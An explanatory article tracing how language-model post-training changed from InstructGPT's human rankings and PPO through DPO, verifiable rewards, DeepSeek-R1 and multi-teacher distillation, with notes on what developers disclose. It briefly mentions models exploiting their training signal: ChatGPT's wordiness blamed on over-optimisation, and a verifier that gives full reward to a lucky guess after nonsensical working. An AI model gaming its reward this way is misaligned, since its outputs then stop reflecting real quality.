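Chang and colleagues hired no annotators for Rufus-Air. All the prompts and answers for supervised fine-tuning came from 17 public datasets. For the final preference stage, they scored Rufus-Air's new responses with Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, and reduced the scores of overlong ones. The prompts for this stage came from conversations between Anthropic's crowd workers and its early assistants, but the team did not train on the workers' choices.

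The reward model's weaknesses limited which prompts the team could use. HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, was too difficult for the reward model to score reliably, and training on its prompts made the trained model worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. Prompts with complex constraints or tool use were unsuitable for the same reason. Anthropic's prompts also noticeably worsened coding and instruction following at first, so the team removed examples with missing or broken responses, leaving 75,815 of 112,052 examples.

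Preference training raised Rufus-Air's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, judged by Claude Sonnet 4, from 83.1 to 89.1 per cent on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent on creative writing. GLM-4.5-Air scored higher on creative writing, at 60.3 per cent, but did not beat Rufus-Air on any other reported test. Human comparisons could plausibly help with creative writing, which depends heavily on taste, but the two models differ in too many ways for this result to show that.

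### What people still supply

Companies rarely publish how they balance human and AI data. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert says that developers now use little human-written demonstration data. He guesses that they still use some human comparisons, but AI labels play a much bigger role. Nvidia, for example, has combined human comparisons from Scale AI with AI feedback for its Nemotron models. Leading companies treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, which suggests that they still find it worth paying for.

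Lambert says that, besides comparisons, people mainly supply prompts, which determine what a model is trained to do, and tasks at the limit of models' abilities. People also supply information that models lack. For AMALIA, a linguist prepared 200 examples on topics such as Portuguese idioms, wordplay and grammar, and the team added 156 about AMALIA itself. Together, these examples contain about 60,000 of the 3.2 billion tokens in the fine-tuning data.

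For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly reward answers using a rubric, a list of grading criteria for a particular prompt. Lambert gives the example of a curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric has hard rules, such as a different culture and period for each artefact, and looser principles, such as avoiding irrelevant detail. Models can write rubrics too. One method for science questions gives a model an ideal answer and has it write 7 to 20 weighted criteria. Human experts can contribute by supplying the ideal answer, which has to be right for the criteria to be useful.

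Models now grade many tests, but Lambert argues that people are still needed to create the tests and establish the correct answers. Otherwise, a model that wrote the training answers, judged the comparisons and set the test could make the same error each time without anyone noticing. The tests for Rufus-Air included science problems by olympiad medallists and national coaches, and tool-use tasks by experts. The AMALIA team took about 3,600 educator-written questions from Portugal's national school exams.

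## How one laboratory's method became the standard

OpenAI was selling access to a model trained to follow instructions more than a year before Ouyang and colleagues published the InstructGPT paper. ChatGPT then gave other developers a strong reason to copy the method. But OpenAI trained its first instruction-following products without PPO, so reinforcement learning deserves less credit for the early success than it might seem to.

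### The models OpenAI put on sale

OpenAI added an early instruction-following model to its API in January 2021. On 27 January 2022, it made InstructGPT models the default there, the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product. It also argued that the alignment tax should be kept low because developers are less likely to adopt a method that makes models worse at tasks people care about.

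The announcement described the whole recipe, including the reward model and PPO. A footnote added that OpenAI had trained its commercial models on the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method", which it would describe in a later publication.

OpenAI gave the details later in 2022, in an index of its models for researchers. It called the method FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". Annotators rated samples from OpenAI's models, and the company fine-tuned a model on the samples that scored 7 out of 7, together with human-written demonstrations. The index listed no model on the API that closely matched the PPO models in the paper. These were the main instruction-following models OpenAI sold:

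| API model | Built on | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | GPT-3 | SFT on demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | PPO against a reward model |

Critics said OpenAI had misled people for most of 2022, because anyone who read the announcement would assume the default models were the ones in the paper. Defenders replied that OpenAI had never said they were the same and had disclosed the difference in the footnote, but accepted that it had done little to correct the mistake.

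FeedME is close to rejection sampling, except that a person, rather than a reward model, selects the outputs. Some researchers count this as a simple kind of reinforcement learning because it in effect rewards the model for its best outputs. PPO may also have influenced FeedME indirectly, through the models that generated the samples. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said these were a mix of previously trained models but did not specify how OpenAI had trained them.

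The popularity of the 2022 API models is therefore evidence for human feedback, and for instruction tuning in particular, but not for PPO. Confusion about how the models were trained also affected research. People who noticed that text-davinci-002 kept giving nearly the same answer to some prompts blamed RLHF, then withdrew that explanation when they learned that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF to train it.

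### What PPO added in text-davinci-003

OpenAI released text-davinci-003, its first API model trained with PPO, on 28 November 2022. Leike, quoted in The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, said it scored higher on human preference ratings "without being fundamentally more capable" than the underlying model.

Scale AI, which had supplied the human feedback, compared the new PPO model with text-davinci-002 in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* Each model labelled 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops as positive, negative or neutral. With four solved examples in the prompt, the older model was right 91.6 per cent of the time and the PPO model 87.2 per cent, a difference of 11 reviews. With no examples, the PPO model was over 30 per cent more accurate than the older model, and about as accurate as the older model had been with examples. PPO seems to have reduced the need for examples without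 making the model better at the task.

The new model was clearly better at rhyme and metre, but it was also wordier. Its summaries of 60 Wikipedia introductions were about 65 per cent longer, and when Scale asked for a single sentence, the new model averaged 42 words against the older model's 23. Scale had a commercial interest in a good result, so its report of lower accuracy with examples is perhaps more persuasive than its praise for the poetry.

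The two models are the closest thing to a public comparison of FeedME and PPO, but their training data may have differed. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) traces both to the same base model. OpenAI did not say whether it trained them on the same prompts and ratings, and it generally used the best data it had at the time for each new model.

### ChatGPT

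ChatGPT appeared two days after text-davinci-003. OpenAI (2022) started from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early in 2022 and used the InstructGPT method with a few changes to suit conversation. To write demonstrations, trainers played both the user and the assistant, and could consult suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these dialogues with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into the same format. For comparisons, it took conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then ran PPO, and repeated the process several times.

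OpenAI did not say how much data it used, but it did disclose side effects of the training. It attributed ChatGPT's long-windedness to over-optimisation and to trainers who preferred answers that looked comprehensive. It also acknowledged that demonstrations can mislead a model when they draw on things the model doesn't know.

Human feedback soon became the popular explanation for ChatGPT's success. The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice* contrasted ChatGPT with Galactica, a chatbot that Meta had released two weeks earlier and withdrawn after complaints that it invented historical events. The newspaper said the two used the same underlying technology and pointed to the hundreds of people OpenAI had hired to refine its bot. The comparison is suggestive but weak, because the products differed in much more than human feedback. Meta had trained Galactica largely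 on scientific text and presented it as a tool for science.

Other things may also explain ChatGPT's popularity. It was free, and anyone could use it in a browser. Leike later said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Some researchers who had worked on RLHF thought ChatGPT would have done about as well with supervised training on good dialogues. Others replied that it is hard to write enough such dialogues, and that ranking outputs gives a company finer control over what a chatbot will say in public. Settling this would require a version of ChatGPT trained without the PPO stage, and OpenAI has never released one. In controlled tests with smaller models, such as those by Dubois and colleagues, preference training improved on imitation. It probably helped ChatGPT too, but nobody knows how much of the public's enthusiasm it explains.

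The chat format soon displaced the older products. OpenAI gave developers until 4 January 2024 to switch from text-davinci-003 to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which it described as an "InstructGPT-style model".

### Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta

Two other laboratories were already doing similar work. Anthropic published its helpful and harmless assistant in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. DeepMind followed in September with Sparrow, a research chatbot that could search the web and quote evidence for its answers. Sparrow's training used separate judgments of quality and harm, which InstructGPT's rankings had combined. People compared responses for general quality, and in a different task they tried to make the chatbot break one of 23 rules, such as a ban on threats. People can judge whether a response breaks a specific rule more consistently than whether it is harmful in general. Reinforcement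 learning then used two reward models, one trained to predict people's preferences and the other to predict broken rules.

These efforts had a common origin. The 2017 paper on learning from human preferences had authors from both OpenAI and DeepMind, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Because many of the same people brought the method with them, its use at three laboratories is weaker evidence for it than it might appear.

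OpenAI used RLHF again for GPT-4, released in March 2023. It also used GPT-4 itself as a classifier, which rewarded the model for refusing the right requests in the right way. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says little else about the training, but it does report that the base model averaged 73.7 per cent on a set of multiple-choice exams and the RLHF model 74.0 per cent. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam performance came mainly from pretraining, which agrees with Leike's remark about text-davinci-003.

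Meta gave much more help to developers who wanted to copy the method at full scale. Its July 2023 paper on Llama 2 was the first detailed account from a large developer that also released its models' weights. It covered the annotation schedule, the two reward models, and the successive rounds of rejection sampling and PPO. But Meta did not release its preference comparisons, so outsiders could study the method and the finished models but couldn't repeat the training.

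### Was instruction tuning enough?

During 2023, many people working with open models thought, with good reason, that they could skip preference optimisation. Alpaca and LIMA had both done well against models trained with human feedback, and text-davinci-002, a commercial model, had performed well without PPO. Most academic groups also had little choice, because they could neither afford human comparisons nor get PPO working.

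The case for training on demonstrations alone weakened as the evidence improved. Gudibande and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers had mostly copied its style, and Dubois and colleagues found that PPO improved a model when extra demonstrations did not. Meta could afford as many demonstrations as it wanted, but bought preference comparisons instead.

The falling cost of preference training probably contributed as much to its adoption as the evidence that it worked. DPO was published in May 2023, and after Zephyr showed that a small team could combine it with free AI comparisons, developers had little reason to leave preference training out.

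A narrower version of the claim has held up rather well, since Rufus-Air became strong at mathematics just by imitating other models' worked solutions. But one of those models, DeepSeek-R1, got its own reasoning ability largely from reinforcement learning.

### Replacing the reward model with a program

By late 2024, researchers had a fairly settled open version of the recipe. That November, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, released Tülu 3, which it trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term Ai2 coined. Ai2 was trying to beat Llama 3's post-training without Meta's level of staffing. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, says on Interconnects that this is a big reason its process was so much simpler than Meta's six rounds.

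RLVR keeps the policy, the sampling and usually the KL penalty, and changes where the reward comes from. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, a program computes

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the response passes the check} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This reward replaces the reward model's score in the training objective. For a mathematics problem, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. For a request such as "answer in exactly three paragraphs", it counts the paragraphs.

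Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and a model solves a hard problem in two of eight attempts. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO gives each correct attempt an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. On an easier problem with six correct attempts, the advantages are 0.58 for each correct attempt and −1.73 for each wrong one. Each rare success or failure therefore affects training more than each common outcome.

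The program checks only whether the final answer is correct. A lucky guess after nonsensical working gets the full reward, and a correct answer of "one half" may get none if the program accepts only 0.5. The larger restriction is that RLVR can't supply a reward for open-ended requests.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the change of emphasis

In Tülu 3, RLVR was a finishing stage that added little to the average score. DeepSeek's V3 model, released a month later, used a similar mixture of SFT and GRPO with more computing power. DeepSeek-R1, published in January 2025, made reinforcement learning the main stage.

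DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to the V3 base model with no supervised fine-tuning. The rewards depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the output passed a simple format check. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, accuracy rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, and the model's reasoning grew longer as training went on. The reasoning also became hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, because nothing in the reward discouraged this. R1-Zero showed that supervised fine-tuning isn't strictly necessary when the base model is strong enough to get some answers right and a program can identify them, but it did not show that the resulting model would make a good assistant.

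For R1 itself, DeepSeek put imitation back in:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a modest number of readable worked solutions, a stage known as a cold start.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.
3. It sampled many responses from the resulting model, kept the good ones, added data for writing and other general tasks, and fine-tuned the base model again on the mixture.
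4. It ran reinforcement learning once more, using checks for reasoning problems and reward models of human preferences for general requests.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller models on R1's outputs. The last stage of R1's own training is still recognisably RLHF, but it is a small part of the process.

Finbarr Timbers, who worked on post-training at Ai2 with Lambert, says on Interconnects that with R1, SFT went from being a generally useful stage to one that mainly prepared a model for reinforcement learning. DPO also began to disappear from the leading recipes as developers moved preferences into the reinforcement learning reward.

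Lambert hypothesises that DPO is less useful to developers that generate fine-tuning data with their own models, which would explain its decline. A model fine-tuned on another company's outputs has learned text quite unlike its own, and DPO's comparisons help correct the resulting problems. Nobody seems to have tested this hypothesis directly. Timbers suspects that some of these changes follow fashion more than careful experiments.

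Ai2's own Olmo 3, released in November 2025, illustrates the explanation. Its developers fitted reasoning into the existing sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR, using demonstrations drawn largely from Qwen and DeepSeek models. For DPO, they paired responses from larger and smaller models of the same family and treated the larger model's response as the better one. Lambert believes this approach has a lower ceiling than R1's, but doubts that a recipe built around reinforcement learning would have been useful at Olmo 3's sizes, between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 also kept the existing sequence partly for organisational reasons, because Olmo 3's post-training was already straining its ability to coordinate the work.

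### Many specialists, one model

When one reinforcement learning job covers mathematics, programming and long tasks with tools, gains in one area eventually reduce performance in another. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces a solution that spread among developers over about six months. A developer trains a separate specialist model for each area and then combines their abilities in a single model.

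DeepSeek moved towards this method in stages. For V3.2, in December 2025, it trained six specialist models with reinforcement learning, fine-tuned a general model on their outputs, and then trained the general model with reinforcement learning. The Chinese company Xiaomi used multi-teacher on-policy distillation for the second half of the process in MiMo-V2-Flash, described in a January 2026 paper. DeepSeek V4 used the same method in April, with more than ten specialists, as did Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra in June.

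This is on-policy distillation with a choice of teachers. The general model is the student, and the training program sends each of its responses to the specialist for that kind of prompt, so an answer to a coding question goes to the coding teacher. The teacher returns a judgement on each token of a 5,000-token solution, whereas a program that checks the solution returns a single verdict. Timbers says the method fits into existing reinforcement learning software with fairly small changes. Developers can also combine it with verifiable rewards.

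The appeal is partly managerial. One team can work on the mathematics teacher while another works on the coding teacher, and neither can ruin the other's results until the final stage. But Nvidia found that combining teachers in a straightforward way gave poor results when their training had differed substantially from the student's. Its researchers suspect that the student's responses were too unlike the data such a teacher had been trained on, which made the teacher's judgements unreliable. They ran the distillation in two rounds, since some teachers were easier to integrate after others. Timbers describes another proposed remedy, which is to distil from a teacher's early checkpoints first and its final version last, so that the teacher never differs too much from the student.

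Nvidia also measured how much of each teacher's advantage the student recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{student after} - \text{student before}}{\text{teacher} - \text{student before}}$$

If a student starts at 60 on a test, its teacher scores 80 and the student finishes at 75, the recovery is 75 per cent. Timbers notes that the student still fell significantly short of its teachers on most of Nvidia's tests.

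Other developers have trained models without the method. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 combined three specialists by fine-tuning on their written solutions and finished with more reinforcement learning, an approach closer to R1's. GLM-5 went through reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for agent tasks, then for general requests. Kimi K2.5 followed text-only SFT with joint reinforcement learning on text and images. Timbers doubts that anyone yet knows how much better on-policy distillation is than fine-tuning on the specialists' outputs. Smaller choices are also unsettled. The Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 teams both changed the temperature during training, which controls how random the sampling is, but one reported that it should start high and fall, and the other that it should start low and rise.

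### The recipes side by side

| Model | Demonstrations | Preference signal | Optimiser | Main reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Written by annotators | Human rankings | PPO | Reward model |
| text-davinci-002 (2022) | Written by people, plus top-rated model samples | Human ratings | SFT | None; ratings select the data |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Written by annotators | Human comparisons | Rejection sampling, then PPO | Two reward models |
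| Llama 3 (2024) | Mostly model-written | Human comparisons | Rejection sampling and DPO | Reward model, used only to select data |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Written by people and models | Mostly AI comparisons | DPO, then PPO | Program that checks answers |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Mostly model-written | Reward models in the last stage | GRPO | Program that checks answers |
| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | Other models' reasoning | Larger model against smaller | DPO, then GRPO | Program that checks answers |
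| MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | Few from people | Varies by specialist | Reinforcement learning for teachers, then distillation | Teachers' token probabilities |

Every recipe in the table still begins with supervised fine-tuning, and all but text-davinci-002 follow it with training on judgements of model outputs. The source of those judgements has changed the most, from annotators to programs and other models.

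### What developers disclose about human feedback

In mid-2026, Lambert said on Interconnects that "almost all the canonical pieces have been moved on" in the four years since InstructGPT. Companies use few human-written demonstrations, and reward models are still used but are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. Lambert limits the claim to what is publicly known, which matters because most of the detailed recipes come from Chinese companies, Nvidia and Ai2, while the developers of several leading models publish very little.

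Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) says that the model "underwent rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" to align its behaviour with the values in Claude's constitution, but names no algorithm. It also says that Anthropic engages crowd workers to improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, so at least one leading developer was still paying people to choose between responses. The card doesn't say how many choices they make, or whether Anthropic uses those choices to train a reward model, to train the policy directly or only to compare versions of the model.

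Later descriptions are no more specific. In the October edition of its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says its three newest models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5, underwent "substantial post-training". It lists synthetic data from other models among the training sources, and for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 it mentions data from users' feedback and bug reports. Such feedback could influence a model without any hired annotators, much as thumbs-up ratings did in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update.

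Preference optimisation appears more often in current reports than human annotators do. Mistral finished its Ministral 3 models with online DPO, and Amazon's researchers put RLHF last in Rufus-Air. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super with three rounds of RLVR and a round of reinforcement learning on software engineering before a traditional RLHF stage. Timbers says Nvidia saw "pretty massive gains" from that last stage, even though RLHF had gone out of fashion. Lambert's judgement is therefore convincing about human-written demonstrations and about PPO against a reward model as the centre of training. It is less convincing if it means that developers no longer need preferences, since several recipes now end with preference optimisation and it still appears to improve the models.
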